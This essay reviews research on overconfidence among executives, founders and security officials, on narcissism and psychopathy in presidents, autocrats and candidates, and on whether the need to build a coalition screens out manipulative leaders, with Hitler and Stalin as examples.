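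Researchers have also measured overconfidence without using options. Some count how often a company's earnings forecasts turn out too high, or how often the business press calls its chief executive "confident" rather than "cautious". Both measures tend to give results similar to those based on option holding. Graham, Harvey and Puri gave executives an anonymous test of optimism and attitudes to risk. Malmendier and Tate note that such tests can include people who run private companies.

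### Investment and acquisitions

Malmendier and Tate argue that overconfident chief executives invest too much only when the company has plenty of cash or cheap credit, because they are reluctant to issue shares that they think investors undervalue.

Suppose that investors correctly value a company at $100 million, or $10 for each of its 10 million shares, but the chief executive thinks it is worth $150 million. He is considering a $20 million project that is worth $22 million, though he values it at $25 million. If the company has the cash, he goes ahead. If it has to sell 2 million new shares at $10 each, the buyers will own a sixth of the company. He calculates that the existing owners would then have five sixths of $175 million, or about $146 million, which is less than the $150 million he thinks they have now, so he turns down a good project. With cash available, he could also make the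 opposite mistake and spend $20 million on a project worth $18 million because he values it at $22 million.

Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, found, as predicted, that investment at large American companies followed cash flow more closely under overconfident chief executives, particularly at companies that depended on issuing shares. Their 2015 paper found the same pattern in data from 1997 to 2012, but the effect was modest. When cash flow rose by one standard deviation, investment rose by 8% of a standard deviation more under overconfident chief executives than under others. The result was statistically significant when they measured cash flow in the year before the investment, but not when they measured both in the same year.

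Better evidence comes from the credit crisis that began in August 2007, when borrowing suddenly became much more expensive for companies. Those with a lot of long-term debt due in 2008 had to refinance at a bad time, largely because of when they had borrowed. Among these companies, overconfident chief executives cut investment more than others did, and the difference grew with the share of debt falling due. A hidden difference in the companies' cash flow is therefore less likely to explain the pattern. But the samples were small, with only about 30 companies in the group with the most debt due.

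The costs of overconfidence are clearer in acquisitions. *Who makes acquisitions?* (Malmendier and Tate, 2008) found that the odds of making an acquisition were 65% higher for overconfident chief executives. If other chief executives made one in 10% of years, overconfident ones would make one in about 15.5%. The effect was largest for deals that took the company into a new line of business and needed no outside finance. When overconfident chief executives announced a deal, the average share-price reaction was −0.9%, significantly worse than for other chief executives. For a $10 billion company, that is a loss of $90 million.

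The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *CEO Overconfidence, Corporate Investment, and the Market's Reaction* explains that theory makes a firmer prediction about the quality of overconfident chief executives' acquisitions than about their number. An overconfident chief executive is keener to buy companies, but may hold back if he would have to pay with shares he thinks are undervalued. When he does buy, he is more likely to overpay.

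### Finance chiefs' forecasts of the stock market

Option holding mostly reflects overoptimism. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, measured overprecision separately. Every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011, they asked finance executives, mostly chief financial officers, to predict the return over the next year on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Participants also gave a low figure that they thought the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. The return should have fallen between the two figures 80% of the time, but did so only 36.3% of the time.

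The executives' average range was −2.7% to 11.8%, a width of 14.5 percentage points. From 1950 to 2011, the middle 80% of actual one-year returns ran from −13.4% to 28.8%, a width of 42.2 points. An executive who gave the average range was assigning only a one-in-ten chance to a loss greater than 2.7%. If returns follow a bell curve with their historical standard deviation of 13.9 points, a 14.5-point range will contain the outcome only about 40% of the time, even if perfectly centered. The ranges were therefore narrow enough to explain most of the misses.

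| Period | Return below the range | Return within the range | Return above the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from accurate ranges | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| All quarters | 30.5% | 36.3% | 33.2% |
| Calm period, June 2003 to November 2006 | 5.3% | 59.1% | 35.5% |
| Quarters when investors expected above-median volatility | 40.8% | 23.0% | 36.2% |

Over the whole decade, returns were above these executives' ranges about as often as below them, so the executives were overprecise without being consistently overoptimistic about the market. If they had been overoptimistic, returns would have been mainly below their ranges. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020) studied 14,800 such forecasts in *The Persistence of Miscalibration* and also found no systematic bias in the predicted returns. Executives widened their ranges after a miss, but the ranges generally remained far too narrow.

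The 36.3% figure is less exact than it looks from the number of forecasts, because all the executives in a survey were predicting the same market return and the forecast periods overlapped. After Ben-David and colleagues allowed for the overlap, the margin of error was about 15 percentage points either way, which still leaves the figure far below 80%. Only 5% to 8% of those invited usually responded, though the researchers found no sign that overprecise executives were more likely to respond.

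Poor arithmetic does not seem to cause the executives' overprecision. In one survey, they had to work out without a calculator how many years it would take $1 to grow to $1 million if it doubled every year. The answer is 20, and 54% of them came within a year of it. Those who made larger errors were no more overprecise than the rest.

Finance chiefs who gave overly narrow ranges when forecasting the S&P 500 also did so for their own companies' projects. Their companies tended to invest more and carry more debt. Investment also rose in the years after such a finance chief took office, though companies that already planned to expand may have chosen confident people for the job.

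### Executives and officials compared with other people

Ben-David and colleagues note that finance chiefs' overprecision is similar to that found in earlier experiments, mostly with students. A Japanese study they cite found that chief executives' ranges also contained the market return 36.3% of the time. Despite long experience and a professional interest in accurate forecasts, executives do not seem to judge their own uncertainty much better than students do, but there is no sign that they are much worse.

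National security officials are also overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials who were studying at four defense colleges and came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They estimated the chances that statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. Another 775 people, recruited from outside government, took one of the same surveys and were about as overconfident.

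Participation was above 90% in most groups, so the sample was not limited to officials who liked taking tests. But they answered quickly, without the colleagues, reports and time they would have for a real decision. Moore and Healy showed that people overestimate themselves more on hard tasks, so the difficulty of the questions also matters. This is not a problem when comparing the officials with the 775 outsiders, because both groups answered the same questions. But the finance chiefs did a different kind of task, so we cannot tell from 57% and 36% which profession is more overconfident.

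Friedman also had some officials spend about two minutes reading a short text on how overconfident earlier participants had been. He measured accuracy as the average squared difference between estimates and the truth, so lower scores are better. The officials who read the text averaged 0.274 and the others 0.291, and almost all of the difference came from the readers being less certain. Some overconfidence is therefore easy to correct and probably comes from a lack of feedback rather than from character. Even so, an official who answered "50%" to every question would have scored 0.250, which is better than either group's average.

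### Founders and hired chief executives

Founders appear more overoptimistic than hired chief executives. Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017), in *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?*, compared the two groups at companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American companies, from 2008 to 2012. Founders used fewer negative words on Twitter and more optimistic language in earnings calls with investors. They were more likely to issue earnings forecasts that turned out too high. Their decisions about when to exercise stock options also suggested that they were more likely to think their companies were undervalued.

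Some of the four measures are more convincing than others. Cheerful language may be salesmanship, and founders may have more practice at it. A founder may hold on to options because he feels attached to the company. The earnings forecasts are better evidence, because researchers can compare them with actual earnings. A chief executive could still issue a forecast he knows is too high, but investors will soon find out. Lee and colleagues use "overconfidence" and "optimism" interchangeably, so their results do not show whether founders are also more overprecise.

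Two earlier surveys they describe also found that founders were more confident than managers. One, of 219 entrepreneurs and managers, compared founders of small companies with managers in large organizations, so the difference could have come from company size. The other compared founders with hired managers who also worked in new companies, and the founders were still more confident.

Confidence may help explain why founders invest more. Lee and colleagues cite a study of mostly S&P 500 companies in which those led by founders spent 22% more on research and development and 38% more on capital projects. Founders may also invest more because they have better opportunities, or because they know their companies well enough to recognize them. The founders in these samples are also unusual, since each built a company that became large and then kept control of it.

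### Why successful people may be overconfident and lucky

Overconfidence can be common among the most successful people even if it lowers earnings on average. Suppose that 1,000 people start companies and 100 of them are overconfident. The overconfident founders choose risky businesses, each with a 2% chance of making $100 million and a 98% chance of making nothing. The other 900 choose safer businesses and make $3 million each. The overconfident founders make $2 million on average, less than the rest, but two of them are expected to make $100 million and become the richest people in the group. If one of the cautious founders also happens to make that much, two of the top three will be overconfident, compared with one in ten of all the founders. Anyone who studied only those three would wrongly conclude that overconfidence raises average earnings.

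This is survivorship bias, which means drawing conclusions from the successes because the failures are no longer visible. The same selection can also happen inside companies. Ben-David and colleagues cite a theory by Goel and Thakor in which overconfident managers take large risks and either reach the top or get fired, while other managers end up in the middle. Bernardo and Welch use a similar argument to explain why overconfidence persists among entrepreneurs.

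The effect can be large even when bold managers are no better on average. If both groups' results follow bell curves with the same average, but bold managers' results have one and a half times the spread, bold managers are about 17 times as likely to do as well as the top one in 740 cautious managers. They are also about 17 times as likely to fail equally badly, but surveys of chief executives will not include those who failed.

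Malmendier and Tate describe research in which overconfident senior executives were more likely than others to become chief executives. But another study found that very optimistic and very pessimistic chief executives were more likely to be forced out than moderate ones. Success can also make people more confident. Ben-David and colleagues cite a study in which German stock market forecasters became more overconfident after their earlier forecasts had succeeded.

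A founder's success with a long shot is weak evidence of good judgment, because the founder may have seen something that others missed or may have misjudged the odds and been lucky. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to know what chances the founder gave the company at the start and what happened to everyone else who made a similar bet.

### Company performance and errors that cannot be reversed

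Companies with overconfident chief executives perform slightly better on average. Miao, Coombs and colleagues (2023), in *CEO overconfidence and firm performance*, pooled 50 samples and found a correlation of 0.13 after adjusting for imprecise measurement, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.17. They estimated that the true correlation lies between −0.07 and 0.32 in the middle 80% of settings, so overconfidence probably goes with worse performance in some of them.

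Bold strategy is one explanation for the positive link between chief executives' overconfidence and company performance. Overconfident chief executives' companies took more risks and introduced more new products, and Miao and colleagues found that a model in which these strategies explain the better performance fitted the data well. Some of the research that Malmendier and Tate review suggests that overconfident chief executives may also be particularly good at innovation.

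But part of the link may come from how researchers measure overconfidence. Many use a rougher version of the option measure, based on how far the share price has risen above the options' fixed price. A chief executive can then look overconfident because the company's shares have done well, which is why Malmendier and Tate warn researchers to control for share returns. In the meta-analysis, adapted versions of their measure correlated with performance at 0.14, and the original at 0.07. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is in the direction expected if rising share prices had inflated the correlation. Survivorship may inflate the correlation further, if the boldest chief executives' companies failed before they could enter the samples.

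Even if overconfidence does correlate with better average performance, it can still carry a risk of ruin. For example, a chief executive might make ten bets in a row, each with a 90% chance of increasing the company's value by half and a 10% chance of destroying it. On average, the company would end up worth about 20 times its starting value. But it would have only a 35% chance of surviving all ten bets, and the high average comes entirely from the cases in which it survives.

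An investor with shares in a hundred such companies would do very well, because the gains from 35 or so would far outweigh the losses from the rest. The employees of any one company, however, would probably lose their jobs. Spreading the risk works only if the failures are separate and each one is limited. It does not help if a single error can permanently harm many people at once. Profits, growth and share prices may not reflect that harm if it falls on people outside the company.

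Some actions are worth taking only if they are almost certain to succeed, and overconfident people are especially bad at recognizing when success is almost certain. When the officials in Friedman's study gave a statement a 0% or 100% chance of being true, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

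## Political leaders compared with executives and the public

Heads of government rarely take psychological tests for researchers, so Steven Rubenzer and Thomas Faschingbauer recruited 121 biographers, journalists and scholars to assess the personalities of American presidents. Each expert answered 596 questions about a president as he was in the five years before he took office, including 240 from a standard test of the Big Five traits. On average, about four experts rated each president, though some presidents had only one rater.

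Two later studies used these ratings for the 42 presidents from George Washington to George W. Bush. *Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency* (Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues, 2012) estimated psychopathic traits, and *The Double-Edged Sword of Grandiose Narcissism* (Watts, Smith and colleagues, 2013) estimated narcissism. Both teams combined the experts' answers about narrower traits because they had no direct test of psychopathy or narcissism. For example, a president scored high on grandiose narcissism if the experts thought him assertive, outgoing, immodest and disagreeable.

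### Presidents and the public

Both teams compared the presidents' average scores with published norms for the same test. In the table, agreement means the average correlation between two experts' ratings of the same president.

| Estimated trait | Presidents' average above the public's, in standard deviations | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|
| Grandiose narcissism | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Vulnerable narcissism | 0.01 | 0.33 |
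| Features of narcissistic personality disorder | 1.05 | 0.53 |
| Fearless dominance | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Impulsive antisociality | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| PCL-R, interpersonal and emotional part | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| PCL-R, impulsive and antisocial part | 0.13 | 0.42 |

Presidents scored much higher than the public in grandiose narcissism. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, the average president scored higher than about 78% of the public. Presidents did not differ from the public in vulnerable narcissism, the insecure and withdrawn form. They had more features of narcissistic personality disorder, which is not the same as having the disorder.

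Lilienfeld's team estimated presidents' psychopathy in two ways. The first divides it into fearless dominance (social dominance, charm, physical courage and freedom from anxiety) and impulsive antisociality (egocentricity, rebelliousness and poor impulse control). The second approximates the two parts of the PCL-R, one covering glibness and lack of guilt and the other an impulsive, antisocial way of life. Presidents scored close to the public on both impulsive measures, but higher on fearless dominance and on the measure of glibness and lack of guilt. Long political careers may screen out impulsiveness more than coldness, as corporate careers seem to.

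Lilienfeld and colleagues concentrate on fearless dominance, but the presidents' larger difference, 0.74, is in the glib and guiltless traits, which matter more to anyone who has to deal with a leader. Psychologists disagree about whether fearless dominance is part of psychopathy, and in this sample it correlated only slightly (0.16) with the glib and guiltless traits. The experts agreed poorly about the glib and guiltless traits. Random disagreement would not raise the presidents' average, but a bias the experts shared could.

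The comparison may be biased because the test's designers meant this version for relatives, friends and acquaintances to complete, and they may rate someone more kindly than a biographer rates a president. All the presidents were also men, who tend to score higher than women on psychopathy, so the differences would probably shrink in a comparison with men alone. Both teams also appear to have divided each difference by the standard deviation of the presidents' scores. If ordinary people's scores are more spread out, the average president is less unusual than the table suggests.

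The averages are also imprecise because they are based on only 42 presidents. Treating the presidents as a random sample of people who could win the office gives 95% intervals of about 0.5 to 1.1 for grandiose narcissism and 0.1 to 0.7 for fearless dominance. Both intervals exclude zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain either difference.

These findings do not show whether presidents are more psychopathic than executives. Babiak scored his managers on the PCL-R, while the presidents' scores are estimates from a different test and describe only their average. A group can have a raised average without any member being near the research threshold for psychopathy. Babiak's managers had a low average, but several scored above the threshold.

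### Greatness and impeachment

Watts and her colleagues judged presidents' performance using a composite of 12 surveys of historians and journalists, along with polls of 64 historians by the broadcaster C-SPAN and 238 by Siena College. Presidents with more grandiose narcissism did somewhat better in the composite, and historians thought them more persuasive, better in a crisis, better at setting an agenda and more willing to take risks. But grandiose narcissism was not significantly related to overall performance in the C-SPAN poll or overall ranking in the Siena poll.

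Grandiose narcissism is only loosely linked to presidential greatness. The five presidents who scored highest for it were Lyndon Johnson, Theodore Roosevelt, Andrew Jackson, Franklin Roosevelt and John F. Kennedy. The lowest scorer was Millard Fillmore, whom few people remember. But George Washington and Abraham Lincoln, whom historians usually place among the greatest presidents, both scored below the presidential average.

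Fearless dominance predicted good ratings more consistently, including for overall performance, persuasiveness and relations with Congress. Eight of the C-SPAN historians had also rated the presidents' personalities, but leaving those historians out made little difference to the results. Eight journalists at *The Times* of London tended to rank bold presidents higher too.

When Watts and colleagues controlled for fearless dominance, nearly all of narcissism's links with historians' ratings disappeared, but its links with impeachment proceedings and unethical behavior remained. When they controlled for ordinary personality traits instead, extraversion accounted for almost all of narcissism's links with good outcomes, and low agreeableness for its links with bad ones. In the research on leadership emergence, extraversion also accounted for narcissism's link with becoming a leader.

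Facing impeachment proceedings had by far the strongest association with grandiose narcissism of any event in the historical record, but that result rests on very few presidents. The House of Representatives had impeached only two of the 42, and Richard Nixon resigned before it could vote on him. The finding about unethical behavior may be inflated because the experts who rated the presidents' personalities also rated whether they had abused their power, broken rules, cheated on their taxes or had affairs. An expert with a low opinion of a president's character could easily have given him bad ratings on both.

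The experts were supposed to describe each president as he was before he took office, but they knew what happened later. Watts and her colleagues think that this hindsight had little effect, because the experts answered questions about general traits and because narcissism was associated with both good and bad outcomes. A simple bias for or against a president would not produce that mixture, but experts could produce it if they tended to remember eventful presidencies as the work of big personalities. They would then give higher narcissism scores both to presidents who handled a crisis well and to those who caused one.

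Grandiose narcissism also increased from the early presidents to the later ones, though not significantly after the team controlled for extraversion. Experts may see the trait more easily in a president they have watched on television. Candidates may also need more showmanship now than in 1820, in which case recent presidents would be further above the public than the average for all 42 presidents is.

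### Expert ratings of living leaders

For living politicians, researchers rely on ratings by political scientists. *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) used ratings of 157 leaders who competed in 81 elections worldwide between June 2016 and July 2019. More than 1,800 scholars took part, an average of about six per leader. They received the questionnaire in the week after the election and rated two statements for each dark trait, such as "tends to be callous or insensitive", from 0 to 4.

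Nai and Toros then picked 14 leaders in high office whom observers commonly describe as autocrats, from countries including Brazil, Hungary and the Philippines. All 14 came to power through elections, so the study does not cover dictators who took power by force.

| Trait, scored 0 to 4 | 14 autocrats | 59 other right-wing leaders | All 143 other leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.99 | 2.77 |
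| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.55 | 2.15 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.45 | 2.18 |

The paper understates the differences between autocrats and other leaders. It reports that autocrats scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on psychopathy, but the formula behind this figure works only for groups of equal size. With 14 autocrats and 143 other leaders, the same test result implies a difference of more than one standard deviation. The autocrats also scored lower on agreeableness and emotional stability.

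The scholars' own politics may have affected the scores, since the scholars leaned left on average and the autocrats were all on the right. Nai and Toros therefore also compared the autocrats with other right-wing leaders. In that comparison, the difference in psychopathy fell from 0.90 points to 0.50, and the difference in Machiavellianism was no longer significant at the 5% level.

Scholars gave the 143 leaders other than the autocrats an average psychopathy rating of 2.15. The 59 on the right averaged 2.55, which implies an average of about 1.87 for the 84 on the left and in the center. The gap between conventional right-wing leaders and those to their left (0.68) was therefore larger than the gap between autocrats and conventional right-wing leaders (0.50). The ratings alone cannot show whether right-wing leaders are colder or left-leaning scholars judge them more harshly.

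A leader's public image is harder to correct for. Nai and Toros chose their autocrats partly because these leaders threaten opponents and fight with the press, and a scholar who sees such behavior will probably call the leader callous. The autocrats' high scores for harshness therefore partly reflect their reputation for it. Undergraduates gave similar ratings to some of the same politicians, but they could have picked up the same image from the news.

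The scholars also may not have distinguished the traits well. One underlying dimension accounted for 53% of the variation across all eight traits in the survey, with friendliness, conscientiousness and emotional stability at one end and the dark traits at the other. Earlier research found that people judge public figures in this simplified way. A score for Machiavellianism may therefore mostly reflect whether the scholar thinks the politician is a good person.

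The 157 leaders averaged about 2.8 out of 4 for narcissism, well above the midpoint. In O'Reilly's study, employees rated the 32 technology chief executives slightly below the midpoint of a different scale. This difference doesn't show that politicians are more narcissistic than chief executives, because the scholars rated people they mostly knew from a distance, just after a campaign in which every candidate had to boast, while the employees rated the head of their own company on a different list of words.

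### Politicians' descriptions of themselves

Ordinary politicians are more willing than presidents to take personality tests. For *Personality and the Policy Positions of Politicians*, Amsalem and Sheffer had 893 legislators in five countries complete Big Five questionnaires in person. Such surveys don't rely on politicians' public image, but respondents may not describe themselves accurately.

Schumacher and Zettler (2019), in *House of Cards or West Wing?*, surveyed 239 candidates for the Danish parliament. The candidates reported much higher Honesty-Humility than ordinary citizens. They also described themselves as more extraverted, agreeable, conscientious and open to experience.

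These results may mean that Danish politicians are less manipulative than the people they represent, or only that candidates have more reason than most people to claim to be honest, even in a survey for researchers. The more experienced politicians reported the highest Honesty-Humility, possibly because dishonest politicians have shorter careers or because politicians get better at sounding honest with practice.

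*Who are the 'dark' politicians?* (2022) measured dark traits more directly, in surveys of 1,632 candidates for German state parliaments. The candidates reported moderate levels, but "moderate" refers to their position on a short scale designed for politicians, not to how they compare with other Germans.

Candidates who scored higher on dark traits were less extraverted. This would be surprising if the scale mainly measured grandiose narcissism, which usually goes with extraversion. The scale may capture coldness and hostility better than showiness.

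Politicians' self-reports also allow a partial check on the scholars' ratings of right-wing leaders as darker. In Germany, candidates further to the right reported more dark traits. In the United States, Democratic legislators scored higher than Republicans on agreeableness in a survey by Hanania, according to Christian Jarrett's summary in the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*. But in Denmark, politicians further to the right reported higher Honesty-Humility. The scholars' ratings of right-wing leaders may therefore reflect more than prejudice, but the pattern does not hold everywhere.

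### The people who want to run

Dark traits could be more common among politicians because people with those traits are keener to enter politics. Van de Wardt, Bundi and colleagues (2025) review earlier studies in *Too honest and humble to run for office?* and report that narcissistic and Machiavellian people in the United States and Canada are more likely to think about running, though many of these studies used students. The evidence on psychopathy is less consistent, and one American study found that empathetic people were also more interested in running, contrary to what one would expect if politics attracted only callous people.

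Van de Wardt's team surveyed 11,610 adults in Canada, Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands and Switzerland. They measured Honesty-Humility on a scale from 1 to 7 and controlled for factors including sex, age, income, education and interest in politics. People with lower scores were more likely to have considered running for office, to think they were qualified, to have been asked to run and to have run.

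| Outcome | Predicted chance at the lowest Honesty-Humility | Predicted chance at the highest |
|---|---|---|
| Has thought about running | 38% | 13% |
| Feels at least somewhat qualified | 65% | 29% |
| Someone has asked them to run | 14% | 6% |
| Has run for office | 21% | 2% |

Very few people are at either extreme, so the table makes the effect look bigger than it usually is. The middle half of the population scored between 4.5 and 6. Across that range, the chance of having run fell by about three percentage points. The surveys also measured the trait with only four statements, but such a crude measure usually hides a relationship rather than creating one.

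Careless answers, however, could make candidates look less honest than they are. More people said they had run for office (773) than said anyone had asked them to (599). Some people do put themselves forward, but online surveys also attract participants who click at random to finish quickly. If 3% of the sample had clicked at random, about 174 of them would have claimed to have run, more than a fifth of the 773. Their answers would have averaged 4 for Honesty-Humility, compared with 5.1 for the whole sample. Random clicking probably does not explain the whole result, because Van de Wardt and colleagues checked for fraudulent responses and it would have lowered the supposed candidates' extraversion scores almost as much. But it could inflate the figures for running and being asked, where few people said yes.

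Even so, the five-country survey and the Danish survey of candidates had opposite results for the same trait, although both included Denmark. This may be partly because they sampled different kinds of candidates. The five-country survey counted anyone who said they had run for any political office, while Schumacher and Zettler studied people standing for the national parliament. Parties or voters may prefer honest candidates for national office. People may also admit to greed and vanity more readily as anonymous members of a survey panel than when researchers approach them as politicians.

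The five-country survey is somewhat better evidence about who is drawn to politics, because candidates and non-candidates answered in the same circumstances. It is poor evidence about who reaches top office, because it groups members of parliament with people who once stood for a village council and lost, and its 11,610 participants probably included no heads of government.

### Swedish enlistment tests

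Sweden's military enlistment tests come closest to a common scale for politicians and executives. For decades, Sweden required men to take these tests at around 18, including a cognitive ability test and an interview with a psychologist. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) linked the results to records of who later became a chief executive, and Dal Bó and colleagues (2017) did the same for politicians. Both groups had scored above the average for men of their age. The men took the tests before their careers began, so their scores cannot be explained by the effects of holding power or by a wish to appeal to voters or shareholders.

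The tests do not measure dark traits. The psychologist judged how well a young man would cope with military service, and gave high marks for emotional stability, persistence, initiative, a sense of responsibility and the ability to work in a group. Someone impulsive or quarrelsome would probably have done badly. Someone calm, sociable and determined could have done well even if he cared little about other people, since charm can help in an interview with a stranger.

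A high average in the interview could therefore mean that the leaders were stable, responsible people with few dark traits, or that many of them were bold, disciplined and cold, like the presidents Lilienfeld's team described. To find out which, the psychologists would have needed to ask the young men's friends and classmates how the men treated people who could do nothing for them.

### The evidence side by side

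The table below gives the best available evidence for each group. The last column lists comparisons that researchers made with the same or a closely related measure. The other figures in each row come from different tests, so a higher number for one group does not mean it has more of the trait. SD is standard deviation.

| Trait | Executives | Founders | Politicians | Public | Groups that can be compared |
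|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | Babiak and colleagues: 3.9% of 203 managers and other staff scored 30 or more on the PCL-R | Levine and Rubinstein: future owners of incorporated businesses were 0.2 SD higher on youthful illicit activity, a weak substitute | Lilienfeld and colleagues: presidents were 0.74 SD above norms on glibness and lack of guilt, 0.13 SD on impulsive and antisocial living | Sanz-García and colleagues: 1.2% in studies with the PCL-R or its versions | Managers with the public, and presidents with the public, both roughly |
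| Narcissism | O'Reilly and colleagues: employees gave 32 technology chief executives an average of 3.67 out of 7 | McCarthy and colleagues: founders seemed less modest than employees on Twitter | Watts and colleagues: presidents were 0.78 SD above norms | Published norms for the presidents' test | Presidents with the public, and founders with employees, both roughly |
| Machiavellianism | Only very small samples | Rapp-Ricciardi and colleagues: applicants to an entrepreneurship school scored lower than psychology students | Nai and Toros: scholars gave 157 leaders an average of about 2.2 out of 4 | No ratings by the same scholars | Applicants with students only |
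| Honesty-Humility | No direct comparison | No direct comparison | Schumacher and Zettler: Danish candidates reported more than citizens; van de Wardt and colleagues: people who had run in five countries reported less | Citizens in both studies | Politicians with the public, but the results conflict |
| Overconfidence | Ben-David and colleagues: finance chiefs' 80% ranges contained the market return 36.3% of the time | Lee and colleagues: founders issued over-optimistic earnings forecasts more often than hired chief executives | No test of elected leaders; in Friedman's survey, security officials were right 57% of the time when 90% sure | Outsiders in Friedman's survey were about as overconfident as the officials | Founders with hired chief executives, and officials with the public |
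| Enlistment scores (not a dark trait) | Above average in Sweden | No matching test | Above average in Sweden | The average Swedish man of the same age | Executives, politicians and the public |

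## Whether political coalition-building screens out dark traits

American presidents score well above the public on grandiose narcissism, although each needed the support of a great many people. The coalition filter may still have worked. If the people who try to become president averaged 1.2 standard deviations above the public and the winners averaged 0.78, parties and voters would have turned away many of the most narcissistic. Testing the filter therefore requires evidence on politicians who failed or lost support, as well as on winners.

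### The argument for a filter

A politician who wants power needs many supporters, and they see how the politician treats people over years of meetings, campaigns and bargains. Someone who cheats one ally may well cheat the next, so supporters have reason to fear betrayal, and they can switch to a rival. A politician who habitually lies to allies and exploits them should therefore run out of supporters before reaching the top.

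Together, the gates can screen out manipulative politicians even if no single gate is strict. If a manipulative politician is 80% as likely as an equally able rival to pass each of five gates, he is only a third as likely to pass all five. But a small advantage also compounds, so if he were 20% more likely to pass each gate, he would be two and a half times as likely to pass all five.

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in his 1999 book *Hierarchy in the Forest* that people restrained bullies in this way long before there were elections. He used accounts of hunter-gatherer bands and other small societies to describe a "reverse dominance hierarchy", in which ordinary members act together to control anyone who tries to control them. They start with gossip and ridicule. If that fails, they ignore the bully's orders, move away from him, expel him or, in extreme cases, kill him. Among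 the !Kung of the Kalahari, people belittle a hunter's large kill to keep him from thinking of himself as a chief.

These sanctions depend on the conditions of a small band. Everyone has known the would-be chief for years, the other men have weapons as good as his, and a family that dislikes him can move away. He has no guards and no stored wealth to hire any. The sanctions also punish conduct, so a cold man who shares his meat and keeps his temper would probably escape them.

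Larger societies differ in how many supporters a leader needs. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow worked out the consequences in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They use "selectorate" for everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and "winning coalition" for the members of the selectorate whose support keeps the leader in office. In a democracy both groups are large. A one-party state may have millions of party members in its selectorate but only a few hundred generals and officials in its winning coalition.

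Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend on staying in power. With a winning coalition of 1,000 people, he can give each member $1 million. With a coalition of 10 million, he can give each only $100, and they would be better off if he spent the money on roads and courts worth $300 to every resident. Supporters in a large coalition will therefore demand good government, while those in a small one will demand favors.

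Supporters are also less likely to defect from a small coalition. A challenger may promise his helpers a place in his own coalition, but once in power he can fill it with other people. If he chooses 1,000 supporters at random from a selectorate of one million, a defector has a one in 1,000 chance of being chosen. Few people would risk $1 million for that, however much they disliked the current leader. If the winning coalition is half the selectorate, a defector has an even chance of a place and little to lose.

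Bueno de Mesquita has used Leopold II of Belgium to illustrate the theory. In Belgium, Leopold depended on a parliament and a growing electorate, and he reigned over a fairly liberal state that expanded schooling and began to protect workers. In the same decades he ruled the Congo Free State as his personal possession, and his agents there used killing and mutilation to force people to collect rubber. His character was presumably the same in both places. He had inherited the throne, so no coalition had chosen him. The Belgian coalition restrained a ruthless man but did not screen him out, and such restraint lasts only while the leader needs the coalition.

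### The argument against

Supporters can only reject a manipulator if they recognize one. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that the most dangerous people are the hardest to recognize. They use "malevolent" for people with clear signs of at least some highly elevated dark tetrad traits. In their view, malevolent people who control their impulses have the motive and the social skill to hide these traits, and many dictators successfully presented themselves as selfless visionaries. They cite Neville Chamberlain, who trusted Hitler's sincerity for far too long, and Harry Truman, who thought Stalin would stand by his agreements. These examples are imperfect because foreign statesmen met the two dictators only briefly and had diplomatic reasons to speak well of them. Allies who work with a manipulator every day have a better chance of noticing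 the deception.

Supporters who see a leader's ruthlessness may want it. People who feel threatened may prefer a champion who is callous toward their opponents, as long as they expect him to be loyal to them. Althaus and Baumann raise the possibility that some voters want leaders who are at least moderately malevolent. Nai et al. (2025), in *Ripping the public apart*, mention a "stark rise in popularity" of politicians with dark and divisive personalities, but as background and not as a measured trend. Partisanship makes the problem worse, because when people habitually call their opponents wicked and excuse their own side, an accurate warning about a politician sounds like any other attack.

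Supporters may also fail to act against a leader even when they all distrust him. Suppose six of ten ministers must resign together to bring down a prime minister, and anyone who resigns alone loses his career. If each minister privately thinks the prime minister is a liar but doesn't know whether the others agree, all ten will stay. Althaus and Baumann make a similar point about Hitler, Stalin and Mao, whom many people suspected of malevolence. The suspicion was not common knowledge, others could dismiss it as slander, and anyone who voiced it risked reprisals.

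When a leader needs only a small coalition, the competition for power can favor dark traits instead of screening them out. Officials who live on bribes need a leader who will protect them, and an honest leader might prosecute them. During a revolution or a violent struggle for power, people who are reluctant to betray or kill are likely to lose to people who are not.

### Two dictators and the problem of missing failures

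Althaus and Baumann write that malevolent people "often" rise to power, and name ten dictators as examples, including Hitler, Stalin, Mao, Pol Pot and Saddam Hussein. They think political instability makes this more likely and that democracies probably select more trustworthy leaders. Their argument is therefore compatible with the idea that coalition-building screens out malevolent people in stable democracies but not elsewhere.

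Hitler's party won 37% of the vote in July 1932, its best result in a free election, and fell to 33% that November. He still became chancellor in January 1933, because Franz von Papen and a few other conservatives persuaded President Hindenburg to appoint him, believing they could control him from inside the cabinet. By August 1934 Hitler had banned the other parties, ordered the murder of rivals in his own movement and taken over the powers of the presidency, and the conservatives who had helped him into office could no longer remove him.

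Stalin's colleagues knew him far better than Hindenburg knew Hitler. Stalin became general secretary of the Communist Party in 1922, which gave him control over many appointments. In January 1923 Lenin dictated a note urging the party to remove him from the post because he was too rude. After Lenin died in 1924, the party's leaders considered the note but kept Stalin, partly because Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev wanted his help against Leon Trotsky. Stalin later defeated Zinoviev and Kamenev with Nikolai Bukharin's help, then turned on Bukharin. He had all three shot between 1936 and 1938. They had worked with him for years and had Lenin's warning, but each thought someone else was more dangerous.

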